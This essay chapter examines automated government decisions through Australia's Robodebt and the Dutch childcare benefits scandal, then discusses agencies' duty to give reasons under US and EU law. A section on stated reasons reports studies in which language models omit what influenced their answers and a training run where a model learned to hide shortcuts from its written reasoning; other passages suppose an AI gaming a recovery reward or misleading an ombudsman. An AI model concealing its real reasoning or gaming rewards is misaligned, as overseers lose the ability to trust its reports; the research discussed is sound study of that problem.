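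Strict rules about weights also have a drawback, because a legislature that must settle every important trade-off may do it badly or not at all. *Kalkar* gives good reasons for letting officials keep up with new knowledge. Under Article 290, an EU law can address this by letting the Commission make rules that the European Parliament or the Council can block before they take effect. Congress can't copy this directly, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) held that one house may not cancel an executive decision by itself. Overturning a weight would take a new law, which the president could veto.

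Congress can still write the main trade-off into the original law, though nothing requires it to. The overpayments law could state that wrongly demanding money is three times as bad as failing to recover money that is owed. That ratio would set the agency's threshold, whoever built the system.

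## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2015 Australia's cabinet approved a plan to recover more overpaid benefits, and its welfare department then demanded money that hundreds of thousands of people did not owe. In the same years, the Dutch tax authority was ordering parents to repay a whole year of childcare benefits over small gaps in their paperwork. People chose the means in both cases, and the Australian calculation was simple enough to do by hand. But both governments started from aims that most voters shared, and official inquiries have traced how those aims led to the harm.

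### A plan to save A$1.7 billion

The Liberal-National Coalition won Australia's 2013 election with a manifesto that listed budget control and debt reduction as its second priority. The government's 2015 budget included measures against welfare overpayments and fraud, which it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Few voters would have objected to recovering overpayments from people who had understated their earnings.

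The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, already compared the income recipients declared with what employers told the tax office. According to the official overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient first and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, made the employer supply detailed pay records.

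The new plan covered about 867,000 mismatches from three financial years, and staff would handle as few of them as possible. If a recipient didn't explain a mismatch online, software would estimate her earnings for each fortnight and send her a bill. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt.

### Income averaging

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no other income. She reports all of this correctly. The tax office's figure for the year is A$26,000, and the software spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights.

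| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income she appears not to have declared | None | 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000 |

Her bill would be less than A$13,000, because she would owe only the benefits that someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would have lost. Averaging also understates her earnings in the first half of the year by A$13,000, but she wasn't claiming benefits then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

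Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, because the software averaged pay over whatever period the employer gave. But employers only had to report the financial year, so the method was least reliable for people who moved in and out of casual work. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, pointed out in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that since 1980 Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take such work.

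Averaging was unlawful because Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for two weeks gets help then. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the federal judge Bernard Murphy (2021) declared a debt invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person's pay was steady. Under his declaration, the government may still use software, and even averages, but it also needs evidence about the person it is accusing.

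The means of enforcing the rule had therefore changed it. Parliament had made benefits depend on fortnightly income, but the software used annual income for anyone who couldn't produce payslips.

### Proving a debt wrong

Robodebt required recipients to show that they didn't owe the department money, whereas previously the department had to gather evidence that they did. Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Recipients who couldn't produce the evidence could face a 10% penalty on top of the debt.

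The department also made it hard to reply. It sent letters to old addresses, and it deliberately left out the phone number of the team handling the reviews, because the savings depended on people using the website. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was correct. Nobody had warned them that the software would then average it and bill them.

In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people responded. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that the trials should have alarmed the department. The commission calculated that at this response rate, 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department never decided how sure it had to be before demanding money,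 and in practice it treated a failure to respond as proof of a debt.

### Who knew

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, the ministry responsible for welfare policy, that averaging did not comply with the law. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the ministry repeatedly told Human Services in early 2015 that the plan needed new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received a document that also said this. On February 20 he agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes to the law.

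By March 3, the draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging, and said the government would keep assessing income as before. Yet the number of planned reviews was the same, and the expected savings had barely changed. The royal commission didn't believe that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped. A cabinet committee approved the plan on March 25.

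Parliament would have had to change the rules retrospectively for people who had claimed benefits years earlier to make averaging lawful. The royal commission was certain this would have met opposition. Leaving averaging out of the document kept ministers from learning what they were approving and spared the government a vote it might have lost.

In 2021 Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he leaned toward explaining it as incompetence. Later investigators, who examined far more documents and witnesses, found deliberate deception too. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the cabinet document was being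 prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, a former head of Human Services. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, partly because important admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

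### Why it took four years to stop

By the end of 2016, journalists and welfare groups were criticizing the scheme. A Centrelink worker told a reporter that staff weren't allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with the website. Officials misled the Ombudsman about the earlier legal advice, and in April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was lawful. The scheme then resumed.

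A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The government neither appealed to a court nor stopped averaging. A recipient who won her case escaped her own debt, but the ruling didn't protect anyone else. Department managers judged the scheme by how many reviews they finished and how much money they saved, so it looked successful to them.

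In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said parts of the scheme were unlawful. That November, in a test case brought by a recipient named Deanna Amato, the government conceded her debt was invalid. According to Murphy, the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from roughly 381,000 of them. It promised to refund that money and cancelled the remaining debts. The royal commission knew of several people who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

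### All-or-nothing recovery in the Netherlands

The Dutch scandal had three separate causes, and some parents suffered from one without the others.

The Dutch government helps working parents with the cost of childcare. The tax authority paid this benefit in advance, based on what parents expected to earn and spend, and settled the difference after the year ended. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the authority treated them as having had no right to any benefit that year.

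Suppose childcare costs €11,000, of which the government pays €10,000 and a mother owes €1,000, but she can document only €800 of her share. A proportional rule would base her benefit on the €10,800 accounted for, and she would have to repay about €182. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full €10,000.

Australian officials had advice that their method was unlawful, but Dutch officials had the support of the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State. For years the court held that the law required full recovery, so parents who appealed usually lost. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the authority could take the circumstances into account, and it later apologized for waiting so long. The law on this point had not changed, so a more lenient reading had presumably been available all along.

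### Suspicion of whole groups

In 2013 Dutch journalists revealed that gangs had claimed benefits for Bulgarians who didn't live in the Netherlands, and politicians from many parties demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The tax authority set up a team to pursue people who helped others commit fraud, such as dishonest childminding agencies. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of hundreds of families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Only then did it ask them for evidence, often without telling them which document was missing.

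The Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families in 2017 and found their treatment disproportionately harsh. Officials elsewhere attributed debts to intent or gross negligence, which let them refuse a repayment plan. A family that might have been able to repay €100 a month could be told to pay the full amount at once.

As in Australia, an insider had objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her superiors that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. They didn't follow her advice, and members of parliament saw her memo only in 2020. In December 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for compensation.

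### The risk model and nationality

The third cause was a model that, from 2013, scored applications for the risk that they were wrong. Officials reviewed those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which it found unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners living legally in the country could qualify for the benefit, and the tax authority could have checked their eligibility without using nationality as a sign of risk.

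The data protection authority also found that the tax authority had used nationality when looking for organized fraud, and had kept unneeded records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

The model only selected people for review and didn't calculate anyone's debt. The Eindhoven parents came under suspicion because of their childminding agency, not a score. But the three causes made one another worse. If being foreign doubled a mother's chance of a review, it could also double her chance of losing a year's benefit over a missing receipt. A proportional rule would have made a biased review much less damaging, though still discriminatory. Removing nationality from the model would have left the all-or-nothing rule in place for everyone.

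### Two inquiries and slow compensation

Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept pressing for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. His party came first again in the March election and he stayed in office, so the resignation brought only limited accountability.

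A second, broader inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), in February 2024. The inquiry examined Dutch policy on benefit fraud over several decades. It found that parliament, government and the courts had all failed, and warned that something similar could happen again.

The government offered victims €30,000 each, canceled many of their debts, and promised more to those who could show larger losses. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied when applications closed at the end of 2023. By 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims, but many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. Compensating parents has been much slower than recovering benefits from them was, because officials now have to work out what each family lost.

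### What the Netherlands changed

A 2020 law let Dutch officials reduce disproportionate repayment demands and added a hardship clause. In 2023, the data protection authority set up a unit to coordinate algorithm supervision. The government also runs a public register of algorithms, but when it opened, no law required agencies to list all of theirs. The unit and the register would help outsiders find biased models, but building a fair one is harder, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

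Successive Dutch governments have planned to pay childcare providers directly, but have postponed the change several times. It would leave parents with far fewer advances to repay, and would do more to prevent another scandal than any audit of the software.

### Australia's second settlement

In 2021, Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement, which gave recipients A$112 million on top of their refunds. The royal commission then uncovered much more about what officials had known, and in September 2024 the recipients' lawyers appealed. The resulting case, *Knox v Commonwealth*, ended in a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on June 23, 2026.

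Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the settlement scheme. The lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion the original package was supposed to save.

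Without a change in the law, the government could have taken back some of the compensation through taxes or by reducing victims' other benefits. The Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income testing* announced legislation to prevent this. The government planned to change social security law first and proposed to legislate the income tax exemption by mid-2027.

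### Rules for automated decisions

The royal commission recommended that Australia consider a single legal framework for automation in government services. The framework would give people a clear way to seek review, require departments to say in plain language where they used automation, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Experts with that access would have quickly caught Robodebt's use of income averaging. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions.

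Progress has been slow. The Australian Government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, three years after the royal commission reported, it promised in its *AI Consumer safety priorities* to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, with the attorney-general in charge.

Rather than wait, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on September 7, 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would make agencies disclose where they use automation, let people override the software in high-risk decisions, and create a fast right of review. More than 80% of the constituents she surveyed were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to make decisions about them, but a survey of one electorate is weak evidence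 of opinion in the country as a whole. A bill from an independent has little chance of passing without the government's support.

Chaney's strongest example came from aged care. For most of a year, a tool determined how much support older Australians received at home, and assessors could not change a result they thought was wrong. The government allowed corrections after complaints and pressure from the Senate. But The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes Chaney as saying that corrections are allowed only for results that are "clearly incorrect", so a merely doubtful result would still stand.

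### The dispute over disability support

In August 2026 Australia's parliament passed a law allowing more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Critics compared the law to Robodebt. In *Robodebt encore?*, Weisenberger (2026) wrote that the law gave decision-making power to a computer program and removed a right of appeal, but also noted denials about the role of automation.

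In June, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) raised a more careful objection. It accepted that people don't always make better decisions than machines, but was concerned about automating decisions that need discretion, and about a bill that weakened the usual protections at the same time. For example, how much help a disabled man needs to wash and dress depends on his home and family as well as his diagnosis, which a fixed formula can easily leave out.

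The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. Robodebt's officials hid a change in the rules from Cabinet and never asked Parliament to make one, whereas Parliament debated and passed the disability law. That approval answers the complaint that nobody authorized the automation, but not the complaint about discretion, because a legislature can authorize a bad way of making decisions.

### What a more capable system would have changed

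A defender of the division of labor could argue, mostly correctly, that Robodebt violated it, because Parliament had required that benefits depend on fortnightly income, and officials broke that rule and misled the people they answered to. This defense is weaker in the Dutch case, where politicians had asked for toughness and the courts approved the means, so officials could follow their instructions and still ruin a family over €200.

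Given the law and the plan for Robodebt, a good current language model would probably have caught the scheme's basic error, which was that the plan conflicted with the law. It could also have tested the software on invented work histories before anyone received a letter. But government lawyers had already pointed out the conflict in 2014. A warning from an AI system would have gone to the same officials, who could have left it out of the cabinet document too. Ministers with their own AI adviser would have done better only if that adviser could read the design of the scheme, because the summary they received left out income averaging.

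A more capable system could also have estimated fortnightly earnings more accurately by learning the patterns of casual work in each industry, but better data was the better remedy. Since 2018 Australia has been moving to a system in which employers report wages to the tax office every payday, which reduces the need for estimates. More accurate estimates could still have been wrong. If a system had been wrong about only 5% of the 867,000 mismatches, it would have wronged more than 43,000 people, and they would have found the error harder to prove. Tribunal members could see what was wrong with dividing annual income by 26, but they might have deferred to a model with thousands of variables that was usually right.

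An AI system's behavior would have depended heavily on its objective function. A system rewarded for money recovered could have learned, as the department's staff had, that people pay more often when they can't find a phone number to call, and it could have tested hundreds of similar tricks. Rewarding correct debts would have favored making it easy for people to reply. Because Cabinet had approved a savings figure, officials would probably have chosen to reward money recovered unless someone stopped them.

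In the Netherlands, greater accuracy could have made things worse. The all-or-nothing rule did the most damage to parents with small gaps in their paperwork, and a better model would have found more of these parents. Officials had time to review only some files, but an AI system could have reviewed every one and applied the law as the courts then interpreted it. The same system could have calculated in advance what the rule would do to families and shown parliament the €10,000 demand. But that would have helped only if members had wanted to know, and many were asking for more recoveries.

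In both scandals, some staff also noticed the problem and objected, such as Palmen and the Centrelink worker. Replacing staff with AI would remove some of these people, though it might also remove the officials who hid the problem to please their ministers. But a system that does what its managers ask could write misleading answers to an ombudsman faster than any official. An AI system that finds a conflict between a plan and the law should therefore have to report it to someone outside the department whose success doesn't depend on the savings, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee.

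## The duty to give reasons for means chosen by AI

A Robodebt letter that explained income averaging would have let many recipients spot the mistake themselves. Many legal systems require authorities to give reasons for their decisions. An agency under this duty could still let AI choose the means, as long as it could explain the choice. The explanation might seem to make up for the legislature not having approved the weights and thresholds.

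### What reasons are for

People need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. If an applicant learns that an agency refused to repair her home because its inspector saw no mold, she can send a photograph of the mold. Courts also need the reasons, because judges rarely know enough to redo an agency's engineering or economics, but they can use its reasons to check whether it looked at the evidence and stayed within the law.

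Writing reasons down can also improve the decision. An official who can't think of a good reason to refuse someone may change her mind, though only if she has to write the reason before she decides.

An authority that explains itself also shows respect, because it treats the person affected as someone who can judge its conduct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler finding that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unwelcome ones, if authorities explain them clearly. This gives authorities a good motive to explain themselves, but it may also tempt them to give false explanations, which can satisfy people as well as true ones until somebody checks them.

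### Three things a citizen may be told

Suppose a housing agency has money to repair dangerous homes. Its software gives each applicant 10 points for every hazard in the home, 5 for every child and 1 for every year on the waiting list, and the agency pays for repairs at 40 points. A widow with three hazards, no children and four years on the list scores 34, and the agency refuses her. She might want to know:

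- **Which inputs produced the result.** Her three hazards and four years gave her 34 points, and one more hazard would have taken her to 44. This helps her if the inspector missed something.
- **Why the rule has these weights.** She may wonder why a child counts for half as much as a hazard, and why being old and frail counts for nothing.
- **What the agency relied on.** The official who signed the letter may have read her file, copied the score, or followed an instruction to spend less before the end of the year.

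An account of the widow's inputs doesn't explain why the rule has these weights. Two agencies could use this same formula for different reasons. In one, an elected board chose 5 points for a child after a debate about childhood injuries, while in the other, 5 was the vendor's default and nobody looked at it. Both agencies could send the widow the same account of her inputs, and so could an official who had ignored the score and refused her to save money.

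Even a printout of the whole formula would show that a child counts for 5 points, but not why. Much of the software for explaining AI decisions has this limit, because it ranks the factors behind a score or shows what would have changed the score.

### *Chenery* and *State Farm*

American federal law focuses mainly on the reasons the agency relied on. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize it. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that they had paid a fair price. It still refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other investors could, because it believed established court rulings forbade such trading.

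The justices found no such rule in the earlier cases. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganization so closely that a strict rule makes sense. The justices wouldn't uphold the order on that ground because the SEC hadn't relied on it, and courts judge an agency's action by the grounds the agency gave at the time.

Part of the reasoning was that Congress had given the SEC the power to make policy on reorganizations, so a court that supplied the missing policy judgment would be using the SEC's power. The rule does not apply to Congress itself. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack 2007) points out that courts regularly uphold federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated.

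*Chenery* doesn't guarantee a different result. The U.S. Supreme Court said that agencies need not justify themselves in any particular way and sent the case back. The SEC wrote a new opinion, this time relying on its own experience, and treated the managers as before. The Court upheld that decision in 1947.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) also required an agency's reasons to connect the facts to its choice. A federal safety agency had told carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1981, under a new president, it dropped the requirement because carmakers planned to use belts that people could detach and leave detached. The justices unanimously held that this didn't justify giving up on airbags, an option the agency hadn't discussed. Four of them added that a change of president is a perfectly good reason for an agency to reconsider a rule's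 costs and benefits. In their view, an agency's reasons can include voters' priorities, but it must still address the evidence.

### Explanations generated afterwards

Suppose the housing agency is federal and the widow sues. Three months after refusing her, the agency asks a language model why a child should count for half as much as a hazard, and the model writes an excellent essay about childhood injuries. Under *Chenery*, a court can't uphold the decision on the basis of that essay, because no official relied on it when refusing her. In 2020 the Supreme Court applied the rule even to a cabinet secretary, refusing to consider new reasons she gave nine months after her department decided to end a program for immigrants who had arrived as children.

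But a later explanation isn't always a new reason. If the agency has kept the widow's data and the version of the software it used, it can rerun her case and show the court how it got 34. The rerun is evidence of what happened, like an official's notes. An agency whose AI agent worked from a typed instruction may be unable to do this, because the agent might decide differently the second time.

*Chenery* helps least when a model writes its reasons at the moment it decides. If an official adopts those reasons, they enter the record on time, even if they had nothing to do with how the model reached its result. Courts rarely look behind the record, but they did in 2019, when evidence showed that the government had contrived its stated reason for asking about citizenship in the census. That evidence came largely from officials' emails and testimony, and a challenger would need equivalent evidence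 of how a model reached its result.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

People are unreliable at explaining their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Caputo cites their work to argue that an official's explanation may not give the true reasons for a decision either.

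Language models, too, can give reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and three colleagues gave two early chatbots multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The chatbots often switched to (A) and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

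Those models are old now, but training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

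In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty had trained the model to leave them out of its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

None of these tests involved a public agency, but the Google run points to a danger for one. If the housing agency corrects its AI system whenever the system writes that an applicant's neighborhood isn't worth the money, the system might learn to stop writing this but still refuse the same people.

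Unlike the shoppers, an AI system can be given the same case again with one fact changed. For example, if a model's stated reason for refusing the widow is that she had only three hazards, adding a fourth to her file would test that reason. Caputo recommends testing stated reasons against similar cases in this way and checking every citation against the record. These tests can expose a false reason, but they can't show that a child should count for 5 points.

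Abiri suggests that if nobody can reliably explain individual decisions, institutions should publish plain principles about what the system is for and what it will not do, and let people have decisions reviewed. If a person did the review, the widow would also have someone to ask about the reasons for the decision in her case.

### What European law asks for

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to good administration, which includes the administration's duty to give reasons for its decisions. The article binds the EU's own institutions, though courts apply a similar principle to national authorities that carry out EU law. It was written with officials in mind and does not mention software.

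The EU's Court of Justice ruled on an automated credit assessment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the assessment found her credit too poor. The judges held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit company claimed the details were a trade secret, it had to show them to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

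The ruling requires an explanation of what the company actually did, so a plausible story from a language model wouldn't satisfy it. But an agency might well satisfy it by telling the widow that one more hazard would have qualified her for the repairs, and she still wouldn't know who chose the weights or why.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to what the authority relied on. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people for public benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the authority to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone to December 2, 2027 the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk. People may not be able to use the right before then.

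Dutch officials decided on permits using AERIUS, government software that calculates how much nitrogen from a farm or road will land on protected natural areas. In May 2017, the country's highest administrative court held that the authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software in full, in good time and without being asked, so that people could check the calculation and challenge it effectively. An opponent of a permit could then hire an expert to dispute an assumption that affected every farm in the country.

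This rule is the most useful of the European ones for someone who wants to argue about weights. But publication helps only if someone is willing to change the weights. For example, in 2017 the same court was still upholding the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits, which was not secret.

### Caputo's dossier, trigger and audits

In 2025 Caputo suggested that AI systems should give reasons for their decisions, as agencies must. In his 2026 article he is warier of explanations, because an agency can plausibly explain a system's output without showing that the system works. He now wants courts to look mainly at how the agency tested and controlled the system.

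He wants agencies to keep a file, which he calls a Model and System Dossier, on each system. The file would become part of the official record, so that a judge could read it and a challenger could dispute it. It would describe the system's data, its error rates for different groups and the ways it failed under deliberate attack. It would also name the officials responsible, record whether human reviewers ever overrule the system, and list what the vendor refuses to disclose. A program that sorts the mail would need much less documentation than one that recommends refusing disability benefits.

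Caputo would require new procedure for any update that substantially changes how many people the system approves, which factors drive its decisions, how it treats particular groups, or its basic design. Suppose a new version of the housing software approves as many applicants as before but gives children more weight and waiting time less. The change would not show in the totals, but it would meet Caputo's test, and the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects.

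He describes this as lighter than the full rulemaking process, which he would still require when an update amounts to amending the rule.

Under the last proposal, deference to audit, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, monitored the system and had independent experts verify it. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. The auditors would include the agency's staff, outside watchdogs such as the Government Accountability Office, and perhaps a central office for the most important systems.

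Audits would make it harder for agencies to use software that doesn't work, but auditors need a standard to check the software against. Robodebt's software averaged people's income as its designers intended, so it would have passed an audit against its specification even though it would have failed one against the law.

Caputo worries about "value laundering", in which officials pass off a political choice as the output of a neutral machine. To prevent it, he would make agencies record how they set the weights and decided which errors to tolerate. Only this part of the dossier could show the widow why a child counts for 5 points. Technical auditors are the people least able to judge whether that reason is good enough.

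He also says he would be proved wrong if the work of auditing grew as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then just be more paperwork.

### Better-looking justifications

*A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) responds to a magazine essay in which Caputo made a similar case for AI in government. Broughel objects that Caputo explains what agencies could do with AI but not what their officials want. He argues that the process the public sees is largely a formality, and that officials mostly shape their decisions elsewhere. Unless their incentives change, he expects AI to help them write more convincing justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

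AI could also weaken the pressure on agencies from outside. Writing an expert comment on a proposed rule used to take knowledge and money, so a good comment showed that its author had a stake in the rule and something useful to say about it. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write rules, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Now that anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing, agencies may give all such comments less weight, and experts may stop writing them. Fake comments were a problem even before chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated.

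In a note above Broughel's essay, Caputo replies that agencies might indeed put on "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI could change officials' incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine decisions directly. For example, an official who expects a tenants' union to test all her assumptions overnight has a reason to drop the weak ones.

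The reply works best against bad reasoning. An outsider's AI system could have noticed that the car safety agency never discussed airbags, but it would have more trouble finding a motive that nobody wrote down. Exposing a bad reason also achieves little if the agency can ignore the finding, as Australia's government did when a tribunal kept rejecting income averaging. Caputo's watchdogs therefore need the kind of reform Broughel wants, which would make agencies answer for their results.

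In *Chenery*, the SEC lost, improved its reasons and then won, which seems to support Broughel. But the second time, the SEC made the policy judgment that Congress had entrusted to it and took public responsibility for it. A model that rewrote the opinion overnight would have produced the better reasons without anyone making that judgment.

### Whether reasons can replace authorization

Suppose the housing agency publishes the weights, gives true reasons for them and passes its audit. The vendor chose the weights, but the agency can defend every one. The law requires only that the agency repair "the homes most in need".

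Good reasons don't give an agency a power it lacks. A man who cuts down his neighbor's tree may be right that her garden looks better without it, but he should have asked her. Similarly, the SEC's lawyers may have had a good argument in *Chenery*, but the Commission, which was entitled to adopt it, hadn't done so.

Abiri reaches the same conclusion about companies. Meta's Oversight Board publishes reasoned decisions about which posts the company should remove. This can make the removals less arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why Meta should have so much power over public debate. The housing agency has a stronger claim to its power, because an elected legislature created it and gave it a task. By giving reasons, the agency can show that it used its discretion sensibly if the law lets it set the weights, but not if the choice between families and the elderly belonged to the legislature.

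Unless the law requires the legislature to vote on the weights an agency publishes, the legislature's silence may mean only that nobody read the file. If the law did require a vote, a defender of the agency could fairly say that the legislature had a chance to object and that its silence counts as consent. Caputo suggests AI tools that would show members of Congress which assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on, and how the conclusion changes under different ones. Members would then have less excuse for silence, but they would still have to vote on the weights.

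A legislature can also grant an agency power on the condition that it gives reasons. It could let the housing agency choose the weights within certain limits, as long as the agency publishes its reasons before using them. If the agency used the weights without first publishing its reasons, it would be acting without authority.

Even without such a law, a duty to give true reasons can reveal that authorization is missing. If the widow asks why a child counts for 5 points, and the true answer is that 5 was the software's default, she learns that no one authorized the number, which a list of her inputs would not have shown. She can then ask her representative for a vote on it.
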